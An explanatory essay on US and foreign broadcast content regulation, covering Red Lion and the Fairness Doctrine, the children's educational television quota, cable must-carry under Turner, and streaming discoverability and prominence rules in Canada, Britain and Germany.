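In November 1964 WGCB, a radio station in Red Lion, Pennsylvania, carried a 15-minute program by the evangelist Billy James Hargis. Part of it attacked Fred Cook, a journalist who had written a hostile book about Barry Goldwater, that year's Republican presidential candidate. Hargis said that a newspaper had fired Cook for making false charges and that Cook had then worked for a Communist-affiliated publication. Cook asked for free time to reply. The station offered to sell him the time at the rate Hargis had paid, which *"Chilling" the Internet?* (Hazlett and Sosa, 1998) gives as $7.50 for 15 minutes. The FCC ruled that WGCB had to provide the time whether or not Cook paid. The station's lawyer later pointed out to the U.S. Supreme Court at oral argument that the commission had treated the truth of the broadcast as immaterial.

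The Court heard the station's appeal together with a challenge to the 1967 rules and unanimously upheld both the order and the rules. White began with the limited number of radio frequencies. If 100 people want to broadcast and there are only ten frequencies, the government has to turn most of them away, so nobody can have the same right to a frequency as to a printing press. He reasoned that the government could even have divided each frequency among several speakers by the hour or the day, which would have restricted stations more than requiring them to share it occasionally, after an attack or an endorsement.

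White also held that the First Amendment protects "the right of the viewers and listeners, not the right of the broadcasters" when the two conflict. By this reasoning, an owner who keeps opposing views off a scarce frequency is a private censor, and a rule that lets those views in serves free speech. This is probably the most favorable reasoning the Court has adopted for a government that wants to shape what an audience receives.

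The broadcasters replied that frequencies were no longer scarce. White pointed out that stations or applicants had taken all 40 of the most desirable channels in the ten biggest television markets. But in the top 100 markets, 84 of the 297 less desirable UHF channels were still available. White answered that existing stations owed their audiences and network ties to an early grant from the government, so an open channel did not put a newcomer on equal terms with them.

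The Court did not approve every application of the doctrine. White noted that censoring a particular program, or letting the official view dominate the airwaves, would raise more serious questions. Broadcasters had warned that stations would avoid controversy if the doctrine obliged them to give away time. The Court called that possibility "at best speculative", partly because the networks themselves did not say they would cut their coverage. It added that if experience showed that the doctrine reduced the volume and quality of coverage, there would be "time enough to reconsider".

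### Newspapers, advertisers and public stations

Five years later the Court reached the opposite result for newspapers. After the *Miami Herald* published editorials against Pat Tornillo, a candidate for the Florida legislature, he demanded space to reply under a 1913 state law. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974) the justices unanimously struck that law down. They accepted that an editor who had to print replies might decide that "the safe course is to avoid controversy". They also objected that the law intruded on editorial judgment, even where a reply cost the newspaper nothing.

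Tornillo's lawyers had argued that most cities had only one newspaper and that hardly anyone could afford to start another. The Court recognized this concern about economic scarcity but held that it did not justify the law, although it had earlier accepted the scarcity of frequencies as a justification for similar rules on radio. The opinion never mentioned *Red Lion*, which makes the two decisions hard to reconcile on chilling. The Court treated the risk of chilling speech as speculative for broadcasters and nearly inevitable for editors, without evidence about how either group behaved.

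The Court had already declined to derive a speaker's right to airtime from the rights of listeners. In *CBS v. Democratic National Committee* (1973), the party and a group opposed to the Vietnam War wanted to buy airtime for their views, but broadcasters had a policy of refusing such advertisements. The Court held that neither the First Amendment nor the Communications Act required stations to sell it. The public had a right to hear about an issue, but the station could decide who would speak. Justice Potter Stewart, who had joined *Red Lion*, wrote that the Framers thought fairness "too fragile to be left for a government bureaucracy".

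*FCC v. League of Women Voters* (1984) struck down, by five votes to four, a law that banned editorials on public stations that received federal grants. The Court said that a restriction on broadcasters' speech had to be narrowly tailored to a substantial government interest, a test close to intermediate scrutiny. In two footnotes, it added that it might reconsider *Red Lion* if Congress or the FCC signaled that technology had made scarcity obsolete, and that it would have to if the FCC showed that the doctrine reduced speech. Mark Fowler, who was by then the FCC's chairman, wanted to end the doctrine.

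### The use of complaints against political opponents

President John F. Kennedy's aides saw that a complaint could be useful even if it failed. In 1963 conservative radio preachers were attacking Kennedy's nuclear test ban treaty, and the White House secretly organized a citizens' committee that demanded free airtime to answer them. The Democratic National Committee used the same method in 1964 to help Lyndon Johnson against Goldwater. The purpose is well documented because participants described it. Bill Ruder, an assistant secretary of commerce under Kennedy, recalled that the strategy was "to challenge and harass right-wing broadcasters" until the cost made them stop. *The Good Guys, the Bad Guys and the First Amendment* (Friendly, 1975) is the original source for much of the story.

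The party was also involved in *Red Lion*. According to Hazlett and Sosa, it had ordered 50,000 copies of Cook's book in advance, told Cook about the Hargis broadcast and helped prepare the complaints. The justices did not know this, though knowing it would not have affected Cook's right to reply, which did not depend on anyone's motives. But the Court dismissed the risk of self-censorship as speculative, although a political party had already set out to cause it.

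It is harder to say how well the campaign worked. Hazlett and Sosa report that 1,035 letters to stations in 1964 produced 1,678 hours of free airtime, whereas Samples and Matzko give about 1,700 free broadcasts. The second figure is more plausible, since the first implies over an hour and a half of airtime per letter. An essay by Matzko for the Cato Institute quotes party operatives who thought inhibiting the broadcasters had mattered more than the free time. The operatives were describing their own work and had reason to exaggerate. Many stations dropped conservative programs, but the tax authorities were auditing some of the same broadcasters, and nobody has separated the two effects. There is even less reason to credit the campaign with the treaty, which the Senate approved 80 to 19.

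Richard Nixon's staff copied the approach. In 1969 an aide, Jeb Magruder, proposed replacing scattered protests with targeted pressure, including official complaints to the FCC. Another aide, Charles Colson, visited and telephoned network executives. He reported that they were "accommodating, cordial and almost apologetic", though his superiors wanted to hear that. In 1973 CBS stopped broadcasting analysis immediately after presidential speeches, then resumed about five months later. Its chairman, William Paley, denied that the White House was the reason it stopped. The fairness complaints were probably the smaller part of the pressure, since the administration was also threatening station licences.

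After CBS gave the Democrats time to answer five speeches by President Nixon on Vietnam, the Republican National Committee demanded time to respond. The FCC, whose chairman Dean Burch had previously led that committee, ruled for the Republicans. The D.C. Circuit reversed the ruling in 1971 and, as Hazlett and Sosa recount, warned that the commission was working in the middle of a fierce political battle. William Ray, who ran the FCC's complaints division for years, looked for a consistent pattern in its licensing and disciplinary decisions. He found that politics had influenced them under both parties (*FCC The Ups and Downs of Radio-TV Regulation*, 1990).

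### How the doctrine ended

The FCC's *Fairness Report* (August 1985) concluded that the growth of television, radio and cable gave the public enough different views without government help, and that the doctrine led stations to cover fewer controversial issues. Although the FCC considered the doctrine harmful and possibly unconstitutional, it kept the rule because Congress might have written it into law in 1959 and was considering bills on the subject. The commission continued to administer the doctrine for two more years.

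The final dispute came from Syracuse, New York, where a television station owned by the Meredith Corporation had aired advertisements supporting a nuclear power plant. The Syracuse Peace Council complained, and in 1984 the FCC found that the station had not aired enough opposing views. Meredith argued that the doctrine violated the First Amendment, but the commission would not consider that argument. In *Meredith Corp. v. FCC* (1987), the D.C. Circuit told the commission to address the constitutional argument or decide the case on other grounds. The same court had ruled the year before that Congress had never made the doctrine a statutory requirement. Congress then passed a bill to make it one, which President Ronald Reagan vetoed in June 1987.

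The FCC abolished the doctrine that August, when it decided the Syracuse complaint again. It held that the doctrine was both bad policy and unconstitutional, and it invited the Supreme Court to reassess *Red Lion*, but the Court never did. As Magarian (2012) explains, the D.C. Circuit upheld the repeal in *Syracuse Peace Council v. FCC* (1989) on policy grounds and did not reach the constitutional question. So no court has held the doctrine unconstitutional, and a later commission could try to restore it if it gave good reasons.

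When the FCC abolished the fairness doctrine in 1987, it left the personal attack and political editorial rules in place. It then failed to rule on requests to reconsider them. Stations had to follow the rules until 2000, when the D.C. Circuit ordered the commission to repeal them.

### Whether audiences heard more debate or less

The FCC found in 1974 that the Fairness Doctrine increased the flow of different views, and in 1985 that the doctrine reduced it. The media scholar Philip Napoli notes in *Lessons for social media from the Fairness Doctrine* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2020) that the later finding relied on broadcasters' own testimony. The television anchor Dan Rather, for example, recalled that journalists at a Houston radio station discussed how the FCC might react to a report, while those at the newspaper that owned the station did not. Such testimony can show that people worried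 about the rule, but not how many programs the worry prevented. Broadcasters also had an interest in ending the doctrine.

One episode in the 1985 record comes closer to measuring the doctrine's effect. When California voted on a bottle recycling measure, its supporters sent telegrams to 500 stations, demanding free time from any that accepted the beverage industry's advertisements. About two-thirds of the stations then refused the advertisements, so their listeners lost the industry's messages without gaining any replies from supporters.

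Other broadcasters described little or no chilling. In 1968 the president of CBS said that the network would keep covering controversial issues regardless of the government, a remark the Court cited in *Red Lion*. Rowan quotes the manager of a profitable television station who told a congressman, "We operate very well under its provisions. We like it." The congressman's explanation was that a record of compliance helped protect the licence against challengers. A large network could afford to ignore the risk, and a station with bland programming had little to fear, so neither statement is good evidence about a small station with a controversial host. The low rate of adverse rulings doesn't prove that there was little chilling either, because a station paid for lawyers and staff time even when it won.

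The economists Hazlett and Sosa studied what radio stations did after the repeal. Their 1997 paper, *Was the Fairness Doctrine a "Chilling Effect"?*, describes the duty to give away reply time as a tax on controversial speech, which would lead stations to air less of it. They tested this using an industry yearbook's listings of station formats from 1975 to 1995, counting any format that filled more than 20 hours a week.

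| Share of formats that were news, talk or public affairs | 1975 | 1987 | 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AM radio | 4.3% | 6.7% | 27.6% |
| FM radio | 4.6% | not given | 7.4% |

The change on AM after 1987 was statistically significant. The FCC's 1981 deregulation of radio, which left the Fairness Doctrine in place, had little effect. This supports the paper's explanation because it suggests that deregulation in general was not enough to produce the boom.

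The doctrine ended for FM radio on the same day as for AM, yet informational formats on FM rose by less than three percentage points in 20 years. Hazlett and Sosa left FM out of their statistical analysis because the yearbook had changed how it reported FM formats. They argue that talk suits AM, whose poorer sound matters less for speech than for music. But if AM stations had to find an alternative to music, many might have turned to talk even without the repeal. The conservative host Rush Limbaugh began national syndication in 1988, one year after the repeal, and other stations copied his profitable format. The repeal probably helped, since a station carrying Limbaugh under the old rules would have faced constant demands for airtime to reply. However, the data aren't enough to determine how much of the increase it caused.

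The measure also doesn't capture balance. A station that replaced its music with one host's opinions all day would count as a gain in information, even if its listeners heard fewer points of view than before. The study is therefore decent evidence that the doctrine reduced the amount of talk on AM radio, but it doesn't show whether the average listener heard more disagreement with or without the doctrine.

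The doctrine's clearest addition to the airwaves was antismoking messages. In 1967, after an activist's complaint against CBS's New York station, the FCC ruled that stations carrying cigarette commercials had to give significant time to the case against smoking. Antismoking messages soon became common on television. Cigarette consumption per adult fell by about 7% between 1967 and 1970, then rose slightly after January 1971, when Congress's ban on the commercials ended stations' duty to air a reply. Health warnings and other influences may account for part of the decline. The FCC stopped applying the doctrine to ordinary product advertising in 1974. A duty to air contrasting views helps the side that lacks airtime, even when that side is wrong. Napoli points out that the same principle let tobacco companies answer news about cancer research with false doubts.

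### Red Lion in 2026

The Supreme Court has never overruled *Red Lion*, but it has refused to extend the decision to cable television, in *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994), or to the internet, in *Reno v. ACLU* (1997). So the decision still applies to broadcasters, whose share of the audience has shrunk. *Freedom, Broadcasting, and the Public Interest*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favors deregulation, cites Nielsen figures showing that broadcast accounted for 19.1% of television viewing in August 2025 and streaming for 46.4%.

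Those figures show that viewers have many sources, but they don't show that frequencies are no longer scarce. The stronger objection is that every resource is scarce, including newsprint, and that the government could auction frequencies without controlling what their owners broadcast. The FCC took a similar view in 1987, when it concluded that licensing gave it no reason to treat stations differently from newspapers.

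Under Brendan Carr, the commission has returned to the older argument, and its May 2026 notice to broadcasters opened with the scarcity of spectrum. In October 2026 the media lawyer Lisa Zycherman responded in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Red Lion Should Be Overturned by Legal Challenge or Congressional Action* that every president will be able to pressure broadcasters over content as long as the precedent stands. Zycherman wants rules on broadcast content to face the same tests as rules for any other medium, which in most cases would mean strict scrutiny. Only the Supreme Court can overrule its own decision, but Congress could limit the FCC's powers by statute. ABC's lawsuit over its licences may never raise the question of overruling *Red Lion*, since a station can win a retaliation claim with that decision still in force.

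## The quota for children's educational television

The FCC eventually set a quota of three hours a week for children's educational television. This is the clearest American attempt to turn a public interest goal into a countable quantity. Under the Fairness Doctrine, by contrast, nobody could say in advance how much balance was enough.

The Children's Television Act of 1990 limited advertising in children's shows. It also required the FCC, when deciding whether to renew a television station's licence, to consider how far the station had "served the educational and informational needs of children", including through programs designed for that purpose. The FCC's first rules, adopted in April 1991, set no minimum amount of educational programming, Walsh (1991) reported in Education Week. Under these rules, any program counted if it furthered those needs "in any respect", including a child's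 social and emotional needs, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

That wording allowed stations to count almost any program as educational. They listed *The Jetsons*, *Power Rangers* and *Biker Mice from Mars*, and scheduled some other programs before most children were awake. The claims were silly but hard to refute, since a cartoon in which friends make up after a quarrel arguably serves a child's emotional needs.

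### Three hours a week

The FCC's *Broadcast Services; Children's Television* (1996), the order that created the quota, attributes the shortage of children's educational programs to advertising. Stations earn money from the size and buying power of their audiences. Children are a small audience, and educational programs divide it further because a lesson for four-year-olds won't interest twelve-year-olds. A station that aired many of these programs would lose revenue to rivals that aired few. This is a good argument for a uniform quota, which puts every station at the same disadvantage.

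From September 1997 the FCC counted only "core" programs, which had to meet these conditions:

- serving the educational and informational needs of children aged 16 and under is a significant purpose of the program
- it lasts at least 30 minutes and airs every week at a regular time
- it airs between 7 a.m. and 10 p.m.
- the station identifies it as educational on air and tells program guides the intended age group
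- the station states the educational objective and target audience in a written report

A regulator can check every condition except the first from a schedule and a file. For the first, the FCC said it would ordinarily rely on the station's good faith and review a program's purpose "only as a last resort". The commission did not want to decide whether particular shows taught anything. It hoped that labels and reports would let parents judge the programs and complain to the station.

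FCC staff could approve this part of a renewal application if the station had averaged three hours a week over six months, or somewhat less with an equivalent commitment to educating children. Any other application went to the commissioners, and the station could try to persuade them that it had served children in other ways. Three hours was legally a safe harbor, but stations treated it as the requirement.

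### What stations put on the air

Stations generally met the three-hour quota. *Is the Three-Hour Rule Living Up to Its Potential?* (Jordan, 2000), a study for the Annenberg Public Policy Center, found that the ten commercial stations in Philadelphia averaged 3.4 hours a week in the autumn of 1999. The broadcasters' trade association had put the national average in 1990 at two hours, so the quota probably increased the supply, though the two figures rest on different definitions. Few stations went much beyond the quota, and by 2008 about 60% aired only the minimum.

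The FCC had predicted in 1996 that stations would put these programs in time slots when few adults would see them. In Philadelphia, 68% of the hours fell on Saturday or weekday mornings, 7% on weekday afternoons and none in prime time. The CBS station moved two of its Saturday shows 16 times each in 26 weeks because it had a contract to air sports, and one of them moved to 5 a.m.

To measure quality, Jordan's team watched three episodes of nearly all 41 programs. An episode earned up to four points for a lesson that was clear, central to the program, suited to its audience and useful in a child's life. Coders could add up to four more for overall quality. *Bill Nye the Science Guy* was among the best. One of the worst was *Pressure 1*, a game show that asked teenagers to spell "commitment" and to guess what the audience would say about a moral dilemma. Sports programs also did badly.

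The advocacy group Children Now published a similar study in 2008, covering 120 episodes from 24 markets. The table lists its results, as Youth Today summarized them, below those of Jordan and earlier Annenberg studies.

| Season or year | Highly educational | Moderately | Minimally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997/98, Philadelphia | 28.6% | 46% | about 25% |
| 1998/99, Philadelphia | 33% | 46% | about 21% |
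| 1999/2000, Philadelphia | 20% | 57% | 23% |
| 2008, 24 markets | 13% | just over 60% | 23% |

The fall to 13% may exaggerate the decline. Next TV's *1 in 8 Kids Shows Meet Educational Bar* reports that a show needed at least 11 points out of 12 to count as highly educational in 2008, whereas Jordan had required only 6.66 out of 8. Broadcasters also objected that the study left out their extra digital channels, one of which showed educational programs all day. But the share of excellent programs had already dropped in Philadelphia, where the scale stayed the same, and the share of weak ones stayed between a fifth and a quarter throughout. The quota secured hours of television, most of it tolerable, but gave stations no reason to improve it.

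It's less clear what children gained from the quota. Congress had relied on research showing that programs designed to teach specific skills are effective. But 45% of the Philadelphia episodes taught social or emotional lessons, such as sharing and self-respect, and the big networks favored these. "We actually don't know the take-away value" of such programs, Jordan said later, in On Wisconsin's *What Is Educational Television?*. The content studies can't show what children learned, because they scored the lessons in the episodes without testing the children.

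Parents also did not take on the role the FCC had planned for them. In a national survey of 1,235 parents that Jordan cites, only 45% knew that broadcasters labelled educational programs on screen. When given the names of labelled shows that their children watched regularly, parents recognized a third as educational. More than half of those whose children watched *Oprah* regularly thought it carried the label. The networks had made the labels harder to recognize by inventing their own symbols (NBC's was a bald head with glasses). The FCC (2005) eventually required all stations to display the same "E/I" mark throughout each educational program.

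### Univision's telenovelas

Univision, the largest Spanish-language network in the United States, interpreted the one condition that nobody checked very loosely. From September 2004, 24 of its stations met the quota largely with telenovelas, or soap operas. One was *Cómplices al Rescate*, about 11-year-old twins who were separated at birth and swap identities. The network's lawyers described the show's educational objective as showing how "friendship, love and kindness" can overcome adversity, according to The New York Sun's *Univision to Pay Record Fine*.

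The United Church of Christ, which had challenged WLBT's licence four decades earlier, asked the FCC in 2005 not to renew the licence of Univision's Cleveland station. Education Week's *Federal File* (2007) reported that the church's expert called any educational content in the show incidental "at best". The National Hispanic Media Coalition filed a similar petition against the San Francisco station in 2006.

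FCC staff then reviewed the reports that Univision's stations had been filing all along. According to the FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2007), each of the 24 stations had potentially fallen short in 116 weeks, by a total of 309 hours. Univision agreed to pay $24 million, or about $3,200 for each disputed hour on each station. It was the largest penalty in the commission's history at the time.

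This was an example of Goodhart's law. Univision aired the required hours and kept its paperwork in order, but the programs did not serve the educational purpose the hours were meant to measure. The settlement tried to fix this by making the judgment of programs partly independent of the network. Univision had to consult a committee of outside education professionals before acquiring programs, and the committee had to report to the FCC every six months. This is a sensible way to check quality without having officials grade television shows, although Univision chose the committee's members.

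Commissioner Jonathan Adelstein supported the penalty but wrote that violations lasting two years on 24 stations were a sign of the FCC's own failure. The commission had promised in 2004 to review whether stations were complying, but it had not done so. It had also not answered some petitions against Fox and Paxson stations in Washington that were filed a year before the first one against Univision.

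Univision differed from those companies because its owners needed the FCC's approval to sell it for $13.7 billion. The commission included the settlement in the order approving the sale, and Univision gave up its right to contest the settlement in court. The FCC had a written definition and public petitions to support its case, which was much stronger than its later case against ABC. But it collected a record sum without ruling that the telenovelas failed the definition, so other stations learned little about which programs would meet it.

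### The 2019 revision

The FCC voted three to two in July 2019 to loosen the rules. Children were watching much less live broadcast television and more Netflix, Hulu and YouTube, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *FCC Makes Significant Changes to Children's Programming Rules* (2019). The commission kept the obligation partly because children from low-income and minority households might still depend on broadcasts.

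Stations can now meet the quota with 156 hours a year, which is still three hours a week. But only 26 hours in each quarter must come from regularly scheduled weekly programs, according to the FCC's *Children's Educational Television*. Up to 52 hours a year can be other material, including one-off specials and items shorter than 30 minutes, such as public service announcements. According to CommLawCenter (2019), stations report once a year instead of every quarter, and they no longer have to air three extra hours for each additional digital channel.

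Under the new rule, programs also count from 6 a.m. instead of 7. Twenty years earlier, a Philadelphia station had moved *Bloopy's Buddies*, one of Jordan's highest-rated shows, out of a 6 a.m. slot after realizing that it didn't count at that hour.

Michael O'Rielly, the commissioner who had pushed for the revision, called it "a modest approach" in TV Tech's *FCC Changes Kidvid Rules, Giving Broadcasters Greater Flexibility*. The change is modest in total hours, but stations may now fill a third of the annual total with material that has no regular time. Parents could find a program, and children could follow it, because it aired in a fixed weekly half-hour.

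Recent enforcement has concerned advertising, which officials can time. On 30 November 2026 the FCC settled with Entravision, another owner of Spanish-language stations, over commercials in broadcasts from 2016 to 2018, not over whether the programs were educational. *Entravision Settles with FCC Over Kidvid Violations* (Butts, 2026) reports that one station ran 15 minutes and 45 seconds of commercials an hour during *Pokémon*, when the limit was 12 minutes. The company accepted a two-year compliance plan, and the FCC cleared the way for renewing 19 licences.

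### Why no court has ruled on the quota

Constitutional objections predate the quota. President Ronald Reagan refused to sign an earlier children's television bill in 1988. His successor, George H. W. Bush, let the 1990 Act become law unsigned, arguing that the First Amendment leaves the quality and quantity of programs to broadcasters and audiences. A numerical quota, which Congress had not put in the Act, strengthened the objection because it is content-based and compels stations to fill hours they would have used differently.

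Supporters of the quota reply that it favors no viewpoint, lets each station choose its subjects and takes up less than 2% of the week. They can also rely on *Red Lion*, in which the Supreme Court put the rights of viewers above those of broadcasters.

Precedents support both sides. In *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994), the Supreme Court remarked that the FCC may not impose on stations "its private notions of what the public ought to hear". The remark was an aside in a case about cable, but it describes the objection to the quota well. The nearest thing to a test of the quota came two years later in *Time Warner v. FCC*, when the D.C. Circuit applied *Red Lion* to uphold a law requiring satellite television companies to reserve 4 to 7% of their channels for noncommercial educational programs. However, those companies only had to carry other people's programs, whereas a broadcaster has to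 air educational programs as its own.

Broadcasters had practical reasons not to sue. *FCC adopts children's TV requirement* (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 1996) reports that network executives had agreed to the three hours with President Bill Clinton before the FCC voted. They also hoped to get new channels for digital television free. The networks supplied most of the programs, so a local station had to give up little more than a few hours on Saturday morning. A station that missed the target could make its case to the commissioners. The one company that faced a large penalty signed away its right to object.

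So the lack of a court ruling in three decades is better evidence that the quota costs stations little than that it is constitutional. Even the Fairness Doctrine, which cost stations more, was in force for 20 years before the Supreme Court reviewed it. The quota would probably survive a challenge while *Red Lion* stands, because a court would apply something close to intermediate scrutiny and few judges would call children's education a trivial interest. The government's weak point would be its evidence that the quota justifies a burden on speech, since studies rate only an eighth of the programs highly and the audience has largely gone elsewhere. Under strict scrutiny the quota would probably fail, because the government could pay for educational programs on public television instead of telling commercial stations what to air.

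## Must-carry rules for cable and prominence rules for streaming

Unlike the children's quota, which applies to the station that airs the programs, a must-carry rule applies to the company that stands between programs and viewers, a position closer to that of a feed.

Congress imposed a must-carry rule on cable television in 1992, over President George H. W. Bush's veto. A cable system with more than 12 channels and more than 300 subscribers had to set aside up to a third of its channels for local commercial stations that asked to be carried. The larger systems also had to carry nearly every local public station. Operators could not charge stations for carriage and had to give each one its over-the-air channel number. Popular stations could instead negotiate for operators to pay them a fee, so mainly the weaker stations relied on the rule.

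By then, about 60% of households with televisions subscribed to cable, usually from a local monopoly that competed with broadcast stations for advertising. Congress feared that cable operators would drop stations to win that advertising, and that the 40% of households without cable would be left with fewer or worse stations.

### Turner I and the question of content

Cable operators and cable networks sued. In *Turner Broadcasting System, Inc. v. FCC* (1994), known as *Turner I*, Justice Anthony Kennedy of the U.S. Supreme Court began by accepting that operators are speakers because they choose which stations and programs to offer. The rule took away some of that choice and left cable networks such as CNN with fewer channels to compete for.

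The government wanted the lenient test from *Red Lion*. Kennedy refused, because cable channels do not interfere with each other and new technology might soon remove any practical limit on their number. The government then argued that *Red Lion* had really been about market failure, which it said also affected cable. Kennedy answered that the broadcasting cases rested on the physical limits of the spectrum, and that merely asserting a market failure does not lower the protection for speech. This makes it harder to apply broadcasting law to feeds, since the usual complaints about feeds concern market power rather than physical limits.

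The government still avoided strict scrutiny, because five justices held that the rule was content-neutral. Every full-power local station qualified, whatever it broadcast, and a cable operator's burden depended on its number of channels, not its programming. The four dissenters, led by Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, considered the rule content-based because Congress had praised broadcasters' local news and educational programs in the statute's findings. O'Connor compared the law to ordering cinemas to reserve a third of their screenings for films by American companies.

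O'Connor's reading of the findings seems more natural, but Kennedy could point out that the rule was neutral in practice. It gave a home shopping station the right to a cable channel but gave no such right to C-SPAN, which covers Congress, so it was also a poor way to promote news.

Kennedy distinguished the carriage duty from the reply law in *Tornillo* because nothing a cable operator said could trigger the duty. He also reasoned that a newspaper can't stop its readers from buying another paper, but a cable operator owns the wire into the home and can silence a competitor "with a mere flick of the switch".

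The Court did not yet uphold the rule. Kennedy and three other justices thought the government had not proved that stations were in danger. The government's main evidence was a 1988 FCC survey in which about 20% of cable systems reported having dropped or refused a local station at least once. The survey did not show when this happened or for how long. Justice John Paul Stevens would have upheld the rule immediately, but he voted to send the case back so that a majority would agree on an outcome.

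### Turner II and the evidence

The parties spent another 18 months gathering tens of thousands of pages of evidence. It showed that the ten largest cable companies had increased their market share, and that many had stakes in the networks they carried. In a memo, one company told its systems to launch a network it partly owned, and to "make one free" if they had no free channel. By 1992, operators had dropped 1,261 stations for at least a year, according to an expert for the government's side. Some stations had gone bankrupt, and others had struggled to borrow money without cable carriage.

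The cable companies had good evidence too. Only 31 stations went off the air in the years without a must-carry rule, while 263 new ones started. The average cable system voluntarily carried stations that accounted for about 97% of viewing in homes without cable.

In *Turner II* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the rule by five votes to four. Kennedy wrote that the Court had to decide only whether Congress had drawn reasonable inferences from substantial evidence, not whether it was right about the danger. The burden on cable operators was also small. Stations had gained 5,880 channels because of the rule, about 1.2% of all U.S. cable channels. Operators had used empty channels to meet their obligations 87% of the time, and 94.5% of systems had not dropped any programming.

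The cable companies proposed a switch that would let subscribers change between cable and an antenna, which resembles a choice duty. But a 1991 study found that only 11.7% of televisions connected to cable had both an antenna and a switch, and only 38% of households with a switch had ever used it. The Court accepted that Congress could reject an option that few people would use.

Justice Stephen Breyer supplied the fifth vote but declined to rely on the threat of unfair competition. Breyer thought the rule seriously burdened speech but was justified because it gave people without cable a wider range of programs. O'Connor, again dissenting for four, replied that this was a preference for content, and that five justices had now rejected or declined to adopt the competition argument. O'Connor also called Kennedy's reasoning on the burden circular, because Kennedy had counted the 5,880 channels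 as both the rule's burden and its benefit, and any rule would seem well fitted by that measure. The criticism is fair, because an added channel is evidence that operators complied, but not that anyone without cable kept a station worth watching.

The cable company Cablevision later asked the Court to overrule both decisions, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the Federal Respondents in Opposition*. The Court declined to hear the case in 2010.

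### What a feed rule would have to prove

If Congress required large social networks to give local news outlets a minimum share of users' feeds, the government would need to make the same showings to defend the law under *Turner* as it did for cable.

| What the government must show | Evidence in the cable cases | Difficulty for a feed |
|---|---|---|
| The company controls access to an audience | Only 1% of communities had more than one cable system | Users can open another app |
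| The protected speakers face real harm | Records of dropped stations, lost revenue and bankruptcies | A post can lose reach without anyone removing it |
| The rule does not favor particular content | All full-power local stations qualified | "Local news" describes content |
| The burden on other speech is modest | Most systems used empty channels | A feed has no empty places near the top |

On the first point, the government can respond that publishers can't easily take their audience with them when they leave a network, so a platform may have considerable power over them even if users have other apps. But Kennedy relied on cable's physical connection to the home, and a court would have to extend that reasoning considerably to cover platforms.

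The problem of content is harder to solve. One clause of the 1992 law let some low-power stations claim a channel if they would meet local needs for news and information that other stations neglected. In *Turner I*, Kennedy noted that this clause seemed to favor stations because of their content, and in *Turner II* the majority declined to rule on it. So the Court never approved the part of the law that most resembles a preference for local news. Congress could instead protect a group defined without reference to content, such as broadcast licence holders, but many of them would produce no news. And a state that openly wanted to correct the mix of views in a feed would conflict with *Moody v. NetChoice*.

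The comparison with cable fails most clearly in the last row of the table. A cable operator with a spare channel could add a station without removing anything. But moving one post to the top of a feed always moves others down, so the rule would displace other people's speech whenever it had any effect.

### Canada's discoverability duty

Canada openly does what O'Connor accused Congress of doing. Its Online Streaming Act of 2023 extended broadcasting law to services such as Netflix. Their central duty, quoted in *The CRTC will go ahead with Cancon rules the U.S. opposes* (Karadeglija, 2026), is that they "shall clearly promote and recommend Canadian programming" in English, French and Indigenous languages. They must also ensure that their controls produce "results allowing its discovery".

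The Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission (CRTC) enforces this duty. Section 9.1 of the Government of Canada's *Broadcasting Act* (1991), as amended, lets it issue orders on how services present programs, including the "discoverability" of Canadian ones. Subsection 8 forbids any order "that would require the use of a specific computer algorithm or source code". The CRTC must also respect social media users' freedom of expression, publish each proposed order and let the public comment.

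The clause on algorithms stops the CRTC from writing a ranking formula, but not from demanding a result that a company can achieve only by changing its own formula. Ian Scott, then the CRTC's chair, told a Senate committee in 2022 that the regulator would not manipulate an algorithm but would want the company to manipulate it to produce a particular outcome. The government later directed the CRTC to prefer measures that minimize the need for changes to algorithms, which would favor a row of Canadian titles on the home page over a new term in the ranking score.

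The CRTC can at least define what it wants promoted. Whether a program counts as Canadian depends largely on who makes it, so officials can check the credits instead of judging quality. In a November 2025 decision, the CRTC (2025) updated the list of creative jobs that count toward Canadian status and specified that humans, not AI, should hold key positions such as director and screenwriter.

The CRTC (2026) published its discoverability policy on 21 May 2026, but the law firm Cassels noted that it imposed no immediate obligations. The regulator chose to work out tailored rules with each streamer instead of immediately applying universal ones, The Canadian Press (2026) reported. Companies will have to make concrete commitments and show how these achieve the expected results, according to Blakes' *CRTC establishes new frameworks for discoverability and Canadian programming expenditures*. Blakes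 expected a consultation in the autumn.

By then the policy had become a trade dispute. The United States pressed Canada to change its position on discoverability, and the issue helped end trade talks between them. The CRTC said in late August that it would go ahead, but it was still settling the dates. Foreign streamers told the regulator that they already promote Canadian titles and that any rules should suit each platform, according to iPhone in Canada's *CRTC to Push Ahead on Streamer CanCon Despite Trade Talks* (2026). Canadian broadcasters, who have had to meet quotas for decades, wanted their foreign competitors to face comparable duties.

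Tailored rules make sense when one service has a small film catalogue and another has millions of songs. But they give officials more to bargain over with each company and make it harder for the public to tell whether the CRTC has treated two companies alike.

### Prominence in Britain and Germany

British law has long required television guides to list public service channels such as BBC One and ITV prominently. The Media Act 2024 extends this requirement to the software on smart televisions and streaming sticks. Designated platforms must carry the public service broadcasters' apps and give them "appropriate" prominence, and Ofcom, the media regulator, writes a code explaining what that means. An inspector can turn on a television and see where the BBC's app appears. The duty covers the home screen but not what YouTube recommends after a viewer opens it.

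In July 2025 Ofcom called for YouTube to make public service programs easy to find, on fair commercial terms, and said there was a strong case for legislation. It was most concerned about news and children's programs. YouTube had become the second most-watched service in British homes, after the BBC. Lisa Nandy, as culture secretary, had also urged video platforms to promote better children's programs and was prepared to consider intervening if they did not. The argument for a duty is that the public pays for the BBC, and other broadcasters accept costly obligations such as regional news, but the country gets little in return if viewers never come across the programs.

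Independent creators, many of whom also make programs for children, would lose places in the feed to the programs given prominence. YouTube raised a more technical objection in 2022, when it campaigned against Canada's bill. If a feed shows people videos they don't want, viewers skip them, and the ranking system learns to recommend those videos less, including to viewers abroad. A promoted program could therefore have a smaller audience as a result. This could well happen in a feed that ranks by predicted reactions, but YouTube could reduce the effect by ignoring reactions to legally required placements.

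Since 2020, Germany's states have required television interfaces to make certain services easy to find. The rules cover public broadcasters, as well as private services that the state media authorities select for their contribution to diversity of opinion, judged partly by how much news and regional coverage they offer. This approach targets diversity more directly than the rule in *Turner* did, but it lets officials choose which private services deserve prominence.

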